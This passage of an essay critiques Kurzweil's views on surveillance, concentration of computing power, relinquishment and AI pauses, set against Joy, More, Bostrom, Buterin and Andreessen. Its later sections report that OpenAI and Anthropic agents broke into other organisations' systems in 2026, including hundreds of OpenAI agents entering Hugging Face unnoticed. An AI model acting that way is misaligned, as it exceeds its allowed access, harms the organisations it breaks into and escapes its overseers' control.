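Kurzweil thinks lasting totalitarian rule is unlikely because he sees decentralised communication as a democratising force. In his account, the August 1991 coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed because a secret network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers had broken the state's control of information, not because Boris Yeltsin stood on a tank. Kurzweil told Fortune (2017) that governments were losing power and influence to social networks and economic trends.

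There is good evidence that communication can weaken governments. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) studied the spread of mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. When people got access, they became less satisfied with their governments and more aware of corruption. The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet.

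Many governments have learned to do so. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2025* that global internet freedom had declined for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions got worse in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and better in 17. In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that if part of the internet fails, information "simply routes around it". That is true of a broken cable, but a government can order every provider in the country to disconnect its customers. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024.

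Satellites make internet shutdowns harder to enforce, but one person can still decide who connects to a network that millions of people use in many countries. Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs the satellite network Starlink, and in 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

The same devices that spread information also let governments collect it. A fax machine in 1991 could copy a leaflet but couldn't track its owner's movements. Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won these contracts then produced more new software, including for commercial customers. Repression and innovation helped each other in this case, which complicates Kurzweil's expectation that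 advances in communication technology will favour democracy.

Kurzweil gives some attention to surveillance. In 2005 he wrote that once people had software running in their bodies and brains, governments would sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it. He saw that they could abuse this power, and wanted judges and legislators to supervise its use. But such supervision only works in a country that already has independent courts and a functioning legislature, so it can hardly explain why a country would avoid dictatorship.

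Several critics think Kurzweil trusts those in power too much. The Cato reviewer, who shares much of his enthusiasm for innovation, worries that he overlooks how governments may use AI to watch and censor their own people. The New Republic finds a general lack of suspicion about states and companies in the 2024 book. It describes an interview in which the podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him about AI and mass surveillance, and Kurzweil responded by talking about "imperfections in the way phones are created". Hawkins, in *The many and the singularity*, complains that the book dismisses ordinary people as a passive mass.

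### Who owns the computers

Kurzweil's argument about prices is also weak when applied to power, because cheaper computing makes everyone more capable without changing their relative strength. Suppose one person spends $1,000 on computing and a company spends $1 billion. If the price halves, both get twice as much, and the company still has a million times as much as the person. This gap matters more for AI than for earlier software, because the company can run a million times as many copies of an AI system.

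The most powerful computers have also become more expensive, even though each calculation costs less. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, studied 500 systems built since 2019 and found that the hardware cost of the leading system had nearly doubled every year. At that rate, the cost of building a leading system rises about 25-fold in five years. Companies owned 80 percent of the computing power in the data in 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019, and the United States had about three-quarters of the total. The data covered only a fraction of the world's AI computers, so the exact shares are uncertain.

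A handful of companies can afford to keep up. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). These companies depend on very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Having so few suppliers also gives governments power, which the United States has used since 2022 to restrict China's access to the best AI chips.

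Plurality's *A Widening Gulf* concludes that machine learning and large AI models strengthen centralised surveillance and let small groups of engineers set the rules of social life for billions of people. Kurzweil could answer that AI companies compete with each other and that people can run last year's best model at home. Both limit what a company can charge, but they limit its power less, because it can use its newest system itself before selling it, or never sell it at all. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, so the public could not use it at any price.

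### How dictatorships end

Kurzweil says only that lasting totalitarian rule is unlikely, and so far history supports him. Dictatorships usually fall when the ruler dies, when soldiers stop obeying, or when people the economy depends on refuse to cooperate. In the 1991 Soviet coup, for example, fax machines may have helped the resistance, but an elite KGB unit also refused to storm the Russian parliament.

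His own forecasts would remove these weak points. He expects medicine to stop people from dying of old age, and that would include dictators. Spain became a democracy soon after Franco died, and China changed course after Mao died. He also expects armies to use intelligent machines, and machines built to obey would have no reason to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is among those who fear that someone could use AI to seize power in this way.

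Automation could weaken an economic check on power. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and companies have served human interests partly because they needed human labour, and that this incentive would fade as AI replaced workers. Some oil-rich countries already show the pattern, since their rulers can pay for an army without taxing their people much.

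A basic income would make this worse in one respect. Workers can strike, but people who live on a government payment have no labor to withhold, and the government can stop paying those who protest. Recipients in a democracy could still vote for better treatment, but in a dictatorship even a generous payment would keep them comfortable only as long as the ruler chose to continue it.

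## Defending faster instead of stopping research

One of Kurzweil's main reasons for opposing bans is that a government strong enough to stop a technology everywhere could easily become the lasting dictatorship he considers unlikely. He would rather have people build defences faster than others can build weapons, and give up only narrow lines of research. He worked out this position in an argument with Bill Joy that began in 2000.

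### What Joy asked people to give up

Joy (2000), chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products can copy themselves. He added that people could use them without large factories or rare materials. He called this danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

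Joy rejected defences against the new technologies because he expected them to come too late and to be at least as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. He quoted the writer Arthur C. Clarke on President Reagan's proposed missile shield. Clarke thought local defences might stop all but a few percent of missiles, at vast expense, but that a shield for the whole country was nonsense. The few missiles that got through would be a disaster if each could destroy a city, and the danger would be worse with a weapon that could copy itself.

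He concluded that people should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting their pursuit of "certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that these weapons would be hard to develop but easy to copy, so terrorists might get them. An international ban followed in 1972.

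This precedent supports both sides. The United States doesn't seem to have become less safe by giving up biological weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the ban and then secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001. Joy knew that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies that companies sell. He wanted inspections on an unprecedented scale and scientists willing to report their colleagues, and he expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy.

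Joy and Kurzweil disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Joy reports that Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Kurzweil and Joy also disagreed about what Joy had proposed. In *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, Kurzweil (2004) wrote that Joy's article recommended giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology. A year later he reported that Joy had denied this in a private e-mail, saying he wanted limits only on what was too dangerous, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. In the article, Joy does write of "certain" knowledge and never proposes closing a whole field. But he doesn't explain how to decide what is too dangerous, so Kurzweil's first reading was understandable.

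### Kurzweil's case against broad relinquishment

Kurzweil makes four claims about what would happen if people tried to give up whole fields.

Kurzweil says stopping research would take a worldwide totalitarian government. He argued in October 2000 that nanotechnology results from countless separate efforts to make things smaller, so a ban would have to reach most of modern industry. Any company or country that stopped would also fall behind, which he called "economic suicide". This argument is convincing for a whole field but much less so for one product, because democracies can hold a product up for a long time, as one of his own examples shows. In 2005 he complained that activists had delayed Golden Rice, a crop genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by at least five years. The Philippines did not approve commercial growing until 2021, and a court revoked the permit in 2024.

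He also says that a ban would drive research underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have all the expertise. The Soviet programme is good evidence that this can happen. But secrecy makes research harder, because a hidden laboratory can't recruit openly or easily get help from outside experts. The Soviet Union had the resources to cope with this. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo also had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless strain and apparently hurt nobody. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, thinks such a group would find it far easier to develop these weapons today.

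Kurzweil's claim that a ban would disarm the defenders is strongest for biology, since a scientist who is banned from working with a virus can hardly test a vaccine against it. The claim assumes that some people would obey the ban and others would not, because if everyone obeyed, there would be no attackers, and if nobody did, the defenders would keep their tools. Partial obedience is the most likely result, so the claim is worth taking seriously.

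Finally, he says that stopping research would prolong suffering. This is the most certain of the four claims, because people are already dying of diseases that research might cure. But he overstated the number of deaths in 2005, when he wrote that each year of delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million American deaths. Heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans that year.

### More's answer to Joy

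Max More replied to Joy in May 2000, five months before Kurzweil did, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought giving up the technologies was unworkable and unethical, and he compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite.

The comparison is easier to assess as a formula. Giving up a technology is worthwhile if

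$$(p_{\text{continue}} - p_{\text{give up}}) \times L > C$$

where the two $p$ terms are the chances of extinction if people continue the research or try to give it up, $L$ is the loss from extinction, and $C$ is the cost of losing the benefits. More thought the attempt would fail and might increase the danger, so the difference in brackets would be zero or negative. If he was right, it doesn't matter how large $L$ is.

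He also considered $C$ enormous, because he hoped the same technologies would end ageing. About 100,000 people die of age-related causes each day, or 36.5 million a year. If a one-year pause delayed a complete cure by a year, about 0.45 percent of the people now alive would die as a result. The pause would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lowered the chance of extinction by about half a percentage point. Counting future generations would make the required reduction smaller. Kurzweil's "better than even" is consistent with a risk of tens of percentage points, so half a point is a small reduction to expect from a pause that works at all. The main disagreement is therefore about whether a pause would work.

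More went further and said that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved our chances of survival, because he found mere survival "ethically and spiritually inadequate". People can reasonably take that risk with their own lives, but extinction would also kill everyone who had not agreed to it.

### The proactionary principle

More later turned his view into a rule for policy. He says in *The Proactionary Principle* that the rule grew out of a 2004 online meeting at which Kurzweil was a keynote participant. The participants were reacting against the precautionary principle. In its strong form, that principle calls for protective measures against any threat of harm, even before scientists have established the cause, and requires people who want to do something to prove that it is safe.

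The revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. It asks decision makers to count the benefits a restriction would sacrifice, to treat natural and technological risks alike, and to restrict an activity only if the possible harm is both reasonably likely and severe. They should also set a date to reconsider their decision.

These rules are sensible for a new pesticide, but they conflict when applied to an engineered pandemic. The principle ranks known threats above hypothetical ones and immediate threats above distant ones, which would put the pandemic low on the list, but it also gives priority to irreversible harm, which would put the pandemic near the top. It also recommends learning by acting, whereas Kurzweil, who cites More's principle with approval, wrote in 2005 that people can't rely on trial and error with existential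 risks.

The precautionary principle also has a weaker form, which the United Nations adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. It applies only to serious or irreversible damage and calls for cost-effective measures. Max More rejects this version too, but it is close to what Kurzweil wants for the worst dangers.

People may also disagree about a risk because it would affect them unequally. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) point out in *Knowing and acting* that companies extracting fossil fuels gain from acting early and don't bear the full burden of the pollution. People whose water is at risk have more reason to wait for better evidence.

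### Kurzweil's programme of defence

Kurzweil accepts what he calls fine-grained relinquishment, in which people give up a narrow line of work while the field continues. His examples include the Foresight Institute's rule against machines that can copy themselves in nature, Joy's proposal to keep the genomes of pathogens off the internet, and ordinary safety regulations.

This approach requires someone to recognise the dangerous line of work in advance, but the Australian researchers who made the mousepox vaccine useless had not expected that result. Max More adds that less careful developers will ignore even narrow restrictions. Kurzweil therefore relies mainly on defences, and in 2005 he set out a programme for building them.

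| What Kurzweil recommended in 2005 | What governments have done |
|---|---|
| Spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, at first mostly antiviral medicine | The United States spent heavily during COVID-19, but in August 2025 it began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million |
| Approve defences faster | Since 2002 American regulators have been able to accept animal evidence when a human trial would be unethical, and they approved a smallpox drug this way in 2018 |
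| Test random blood samples around the world for new pathogens | Many countries test sewage for known viruses, but no worldwide blood programme appears to exist |
| Strengthen the World Health Organization | Its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but the United States left in January 2026 |
| Be ready to strike first at terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction | The United States had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that inspectors never found |

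Kurzweil's advice on antiviral medicine was good, but governments have followed it only in part. One reason is that the free market, which he trusts elsewhere, does little to produce vaccines against viruses that don't exist yet, because nobody wants to buy them. Taxpayers have to fund them instead, and they lose interest between epidemics.

His programme also involves a lot of surveillance. In 2005 he noted that intelligence agencies already searched phone calls and internet traffic for keywords, and he expected them to have dust-sized reconnaissance devices before 2010. He discussed giving the police a supervised "trapdoor" into encrypted messages. He admitted that no technology would resolve the conflict between security and civil liberties.

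Trapdoors can also help attackers. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several phone companies and reached the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The more attackers a defence has to catch before they act, the more people the government has to watch. A defence that had to catch every attacker might need something like the totalitarian state that Kurzweil warns broad relinquishment would require.

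### The comparison with computer viruses

Kurzweil's main evidence that defenders can win is their record against computer viruses. In his reply to Joy, he estimated the damage they do at "much less than one-tenth of 1 percent" of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He didn't show how he got this figure.

The 0.1 percent figure was probably too low even then. The research firm Computer Economics estimated that malicious software cost the world $17.1 billion in 2000. For that to be 0.1 percent of the benefit from computers, the benefit would have had to be $17.1 trillion, or half of the world's economic output.

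In 2024, Americans reported to the FBI that they had lost $16.6 billion to internet crime. The think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies and the security company McAfee estimated the worldwide loss at $945 billion in 2020.

| Estimate | Loss | Benefit needed for the loss to be 0.1% | Total economic output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Economics, world, 2000 | $17.1 billion | $17.1 trillion | about $34 trillion |
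| FBI, United States, 2024 | $16.6 billion | $16.6 trillion | about $29 trillion |
| CSIS and McAfee, world, 2020 | $945 billion | $945 trillion | about $85 trillion |

None of these figures is exact. The FBI's total consists largely of scams that don't require a virus, but it leaves out unreported crimes. McAfee had an incentive to overestimate losses because it sells protection against them. The benefits are uncertain too, because economic output leaves out much of the value of free services. But if the worldwide estimate is roughly right, losses were about 1.1 percent of world output, and Kurzweil's limit would be about eleven times too low even if computers deserved credit for all of that output.

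His broader point still holds, since almost nobody would give up computers to get rid of cybercrime. But while people can absorb a loss of 1 percent every year, they can't live with a 1 percent annual chance of extinction for very long.

Kurzweil anticipated part of this objection. He argued that people release computer viruses partly because the viruses rarely kill anyone, and that society would respond much more forcefully to something lethal. He is probably right about both. But if one successful attack can kill millions, a smaller number of attackers is still enough to cause a disaster, and a forceful response still takes time.

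Software is also unusually easy to repair. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. A virus called WannaCry began exploiting the flaw 59 days later, and English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments because many organisations had not installed the fix, which was free and took minutes to download. With a biological virus, defenders have to manufacture the remedy and get it into people's bodies, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

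Kurzweil blames regulation for much of the difference. He says software defences improve quickly because the industry is almost unregulated and the necessary knowledge is widely available, and that restricting this knowledge would have helped attackers. But security researchers who find a flaw commonly tell only the manufacturer at first and wait, often for 90 days, before publishing the details. This gives defenders a head start and is a good example of the fine-grained restraint that Kurzweil supports.

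### When attack outruns defence

Nick Bostrom has described how Kurzweil's strategy could fail. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn might also hold a black ball, a technology that, as *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes him, "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". He sets the threshold for this devastation at the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

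"By default" refers to the world as it is now. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* explains that states can't watch people closely enough to reliably stop small groups from breaking the law. Bostrom adds that there is no effective world government, and that among billions of people some will always want to cause destruction. He thinks that if a black ball exists, civilisation could survive only with far stronger policing and global cooperation. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones.

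Michael Dertouzos, who directed the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was more relaxed about this. He and Kurzweil both rejected relinquishment in their exchange, *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. Dertouzos argued that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology depends on the ratio of good to evil people, which stays fairly constant.

The danger can grow even if he is right about the ratio. Suppose each year one in a million of the people who can make a pandemic virus tries to release one. The first row of the table uses the estimate that about 30,000 people can already assemble an influenza virus.

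| People able to make the virus | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance that one gets past a defence that stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% | 3% |
| 300 million | 300 | nearly 100% | 95% |

A hundredfold increase in the number of people able to make an attempt would cancel the effect of a defence that stops 99 attempts out of 100. Such an increase is plausible under Kurzweil's law, since the tools would keep getting cheaper. Defenders would then have to improve just as quickly to keep the risk where it is.

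Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean cheap, simple instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Whether a discovery becomes such a recipe depends partly on which technologies come first, since a virus is much less dangerous if most people are already immune. But some recipes might be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else had been invented. Nielsen thinks a form of grey goo could plausibly be one. The only protection against such a recipe would be to stop the research that leads to it.

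Kurzweil's strategy could work indefinitely if no such recipe is possible, but if even one is, Joy is right that people must refrain from pursuing some knowledge. Nobody can know in advance whether such a recipe is possible, so it makes sense to build defences and be prepared to stop particular lines of research.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a similar proposal in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better air filtering, early detection of outbreaks and more secure software. Kurzweil expects defence to keep up if technology in general advances, while Buterin thinks people have to choose which technologies to advance. Buterin's choices also avoid some of the danger in Kurzweil's, because an attacker could turn protective nanobots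 into a weapon but could do very little with an air filter.

Buterin doesn't rule out slowing down. In January 2025 he suggested that if milder rules failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would need a new authorisation from international bodies every week and would stop working without it. The cut would give defenders time to prepare for a dangerous new AI system.

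### Research that people have held back

Biologists have shown that a temporary halt can work. In the 1970s they stopped some gene-splicing experiments for fear of adding genes for poisons to germs that spread easily. By Kurzweil's account, the moratorium lasted ten months and ended with the Asilomar guidelines. Relatively few laboratories could do the work then, and many depended on government grants, so getting them to cooperate was fairly easy. The biologists also knew what had to happen before they could start again.

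The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria in December 2024 acted much earlier, when they thought such bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers not create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe, and that funders not support the attempt. They didn't object to making mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs. Kate Adamala, one of the scientists, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

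The agreement on mirror bacteria is about as close to fine-grained relinquishment as one could hope for. It also casts doubt on Kurzweil's claim that a halt would leave the expertise to the worst people, because making a mirror cell still requires many difficult advances, and a secret group would have to achieve them without the best laboratories. But this was an easy case, since no company was making money from mirror bacteria. The agreement is also voluntary, so a determined government could ignore it.

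OpenAI had much more to lose when it restricted its GPT-6 Astra model. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. OpenAI continued the research but limited who could use the result.

The restriction could help defenders if they use the time to find and repair flaws. If models that run on home computers still catch up with the best models within a year, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, defenders have about a year at most. That time also has to cover installing the fixes, and the hospitals hit by WannaCry had not installed one that had been available for almost two months.

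### Whether anyone can slow AI down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly (Fortune, 2023).

Kurzweil did not sign the open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4". In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) said that this criterion was too vague to be practical. He also warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not, and that a pause would delay benefits in medicine, education and energy. He wanted a "more tailored" approach but did not describe one.

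The objection about vagueness was fair, but the vagueness was easy to fix. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would cover models larger than GPT-4, not AI research in general. But OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so other companies could not tell whether their models were larger. That October, President Biden's executive order on AI used a clearer test, the number of calculations in a training run, to decide which models companies had to report.

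His warning about competition was more important, and events in 2023 supported it. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) found that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had barely responded a day after the letter came out. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast that AI needed regulation, but he didn't endorse a moratorium. After six months the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation about the risk. No laboratory had paused, and Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and that he had not expected them to stop.

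Competition still strongly influenced AI development in early 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless paused some of their work after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had halted some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until August 28. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI also paused other training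 and testing in which its most capable models used tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

So companies can slow down without a totalitarian government forcing them to. But the pauses were short compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has been rising by about 14 points a year, or about half a point every two weeks, while OpenAI's best model gained 17 points between August 2025 and September 2026. Competitors also kept going, as Kurzweil had warned in 2023. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, days after news of OpenAI's latest pause.

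Dario Amodei tried to address this problem in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). No company can carry out the other two proposals alone. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

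The American government could make companies coordinate, but the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026) that the president had rejected the idea of slowing them down. His government did agree that month to a dialogue with China about advanced AI, and he signed an accord on safety controls with six technology companies, but the accord is voluntary.

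A government's refusal to slow AI doesn't show that slowing it is impossible. The most advanced AI is easier to control than biology in one respect, because training it takes enormous data centres and chips that only a few suppliers can make. Inspectors could find such a data centre much more easily than a small laboratory working on a virus. Kurzweil describes countless separate projects, which fits the spread of older AI models better than the training of new ones. A limit on the largest training runs would not stop people from using existing models, but it could give defenders more time before the next advance.

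Such a limit would not be broad relinquishment either. Kurzweil's own 2005 programme allows for "well-defined and targeted temporary moratoriums", and a pause on only the largest training runs could meet that description. To answer his objection about competition, the pause would have to include China as well as the American companies, and each country would need some way to check the other's data centres.

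## How other advocates of acceleration treat the same risks

Some people who share Kurzweil's forecast would object even to a pause that included China, because they don't think AI is dangerous enough to need one. Marc Andreessen thinks most of the harms people fear from AI are imaginary. Dario Amodei also expects very fast progress, but he has written about 20,000 words on how it could go wrong.

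### Andreessen on five feared harms

Andreessen, who helped write the first popular web browser and co-founded the technology venture capital firm a16z, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's website in June 2023. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reports in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’...* The essay discusses five feared harms and accepts only one as a real danger.

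He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill everyone a category error. He argues that animals fight to survive because evolution made them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply to the essay, objects that this claim makes many questionable assumptions, including that only living things can pursue goals. A chess program isn't alive, but it will still take a careless opponent's queen, and Bostrom's paperclip maker would have a goal in the same sense.

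Andreessen also asks, fairly, what observation would prove the pessimists wrong. His own claim that people control AI can be tested in the same way. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before OpenAI knew about it. The incident shows that a company can own an AI system and still fail to control what it does, though it doesn't show that AI will kill anyone.

The second fear is that AI will damage society by spreading hate speech and false information. Andreessen accepts that every country bans some content. But after closely watching the disputes over social media moderation, he concluded that any system for restricting speech keeps growing, because governments and activists always ask for more. He expects the fight over AI to matter far more, because he thinks AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world".

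If Andreessen is right about the control layer, whoever runs it will have extraordinary power, even if nobody censors anything. He worries about activists and China having this power, but not about the companies his firm invests in.

He also says that worry about social harm branched off from worry about extinction, but Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, trace the two concerns to different fields. Research on social harm grew out of work on unfair algorithms and the social study of science, while research on losing control has roots in control theory. The paper also finds that people in both groups support many of the same policies. The two concerns still need separate answers, because even a good argument against censorship doesn't address the fear of losing control of AI.

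### His case on jobs and inequality

Andreessen argues that the worry about jobs rests on the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken idea that there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. Like Kurzweil, he expects technology to create new jobs as it removes old ones. He also says that more productive workers earn more, the assumption that Acemoglu and Johnson criticise. He thinks that if AI replaced all existing labour, prices would fall almost to zero and demand for new products would rise enormously.

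Four months later, Andreessen (2023) added an argument from comparative advantage in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. According to this principle, developed by the economist David Ricardo in the nineteenth century, someone who is better than everyone else at everything still gains by concentrating on what they do best and buying the rest. Andreessen says this guarantees high employment at any level of technology. The table gives an invented example.

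| | Reports in an hour | Designs in an hour | Designs given up for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The AI system is better than the person at both making designs and writing reports. But it gives up ten designs for every report it writes, while the person gives up only two. If the number of AI systems is limited, they should make designs and the person should write reports, so the person still has a job.

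The person may not earn much from it, though. If the AI system can write a report for one cent, nobody would pay a person more than that for the same report. A person who takes an hour to write one would earn at most a cent an hour. Comparative advantage can therefore keep everyone employed at wages too low to live on, unless the things they need become just as cheap. Kurzweil expects a basic income to help people in this position. Andreessen rejects one because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals".

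In *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article*, Dawson agrees that employment will probably stay strong. But he thinks the disruption could be brutal for people whose jobs disappear or change, and notes that workers' share of American output has already fallen substantially.

Andreessen answers the worry about inequality much as Kurzweil does. He argues that the owner of a technology makes the most money by selling it to as many people as possible, so even a greedy owner will eventually sell it to everyone. His example is Tesla, which used the profits from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper cars and made Elon Musk the richest man in the world. He blames inequality on housing, education and health care, where he says governments keep new technology out.

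The manifesto also cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the value it creates. If an AI system created $10 trillion of value, the other 98 percent, shared equally among 8 billion people, would be $1,225 each. If a thousand shareholders owned the company that built it, their 2 percent would be $200 million each. Everyone would gain, as Andreessen says, but the gap between each shareholder and everyone else would widen by almost $200 million. Nordhaus based his estimate on past technologies, and the owners of AI might keep a larger share if few companies can afford to build it.

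### The danger he accepts, and the one he fears most

Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He doesn't think a ban could prevent this, because AI isn't rare like plutonium and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. He thinks stopping them all would take a totalitarian world government.

Kurzweil and Joy used a comparison with plutonium to argue for withholding the 1918 flu genome, whereas Andreessen uses the same comparison to argue that withholding AI is pointless. Both conclusions can be right, because a single genome sequence is easier to withhold than a whole field like AI.

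He proposes two remedies. The police can enforce existing laws against hacking, theft and making biological weapons, and defenders can use AI to protect computers and guard against pathogens. Law enforcement works best against people who fear prison, and would do little to deter someone willing to die in a pandemic they started. Using AI for defence is Kurzweil's strategy, and it has the same problem that defences may come too late.

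Andreessen then adds what he considers the greatest danger, that China will lead the world in AI and spread its methods of controlling people. So he does take the concentration of power seriously when he expects the Chinese government to have it. His answer is for the United States to build AI as fast as possible.

He also wants developers to be free to publish AI models for anyone to use, which is hard to reconcile with this fear. Chinese developers can download published American models too, which makes it harder to stay ahead of China. Publishing models may still be a good idea, because it limits the power of the largest American companies.

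### A manifesto against risk management

In his manifesto of October 2023, Andreessen is much less interested in weighing dangers. In a section called "The Enemy", he says that people have spent six decades demoralising society under names such as "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He writes that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people.

Andreessen's list of "patron saints" includes Kurzweil, who organised much of his discussion of danger around existential risk, and John von Neumann, who reportedly thought nuclear war almost certain. Andreessen admires their confidence in technology but doesn't mention the dangers they feared.

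Andreessen also changes Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns slightly. Kurzweil presents it as a description of what happens, even through wars and depressions, while Andreessen wants people to push technology forward deliberately to make sure the law holds. If Kurzweil is right, this push is hardly necessary, and regulators can't do nearly as much damage as Andreessen fears. Andreessen also distances himself somewhat from the grander predictions, saying that he and his allies are "not Utopians".

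Andreessen justifies his hostility to caution by counting the lives that AI could save, and he calls the deaths that would result from slowing it down a form of murder. Kurzweil and Max More make a milder version of this argument when they count the deaths that a delay in medicine would cause. But anyone who counts those deaths must also count the people who would die if a company released a dangerous system too early. Andreessen counts only the deaths from delay, so he always concludes that going faster is better.

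Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) points out that Andreessen's firm has a written code of ethics, and that he sits on the board of Meta, which employs many people to work on "trust and safety", another item on his list. Andreessen had also called for major efforts in biological defence four months earlier, which is a kind of risk management.

Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who has founded two AI companies, also calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*, he argues that optimists should work to reduce the risks instead of treating the people who notice them as enemies. Kurzweil's position is closer to Marcus's than to Andreessen's manifesto.

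### Effective accelerationism and humanity's successors

Andreessen's list of saints begins with two pseudonymous leaders of effective accelerationism (e/acc). One of them, "Beff Jezos", is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* notes that Andreessen also put "e/acc" in his Twitter name and borrowed the movement's language.

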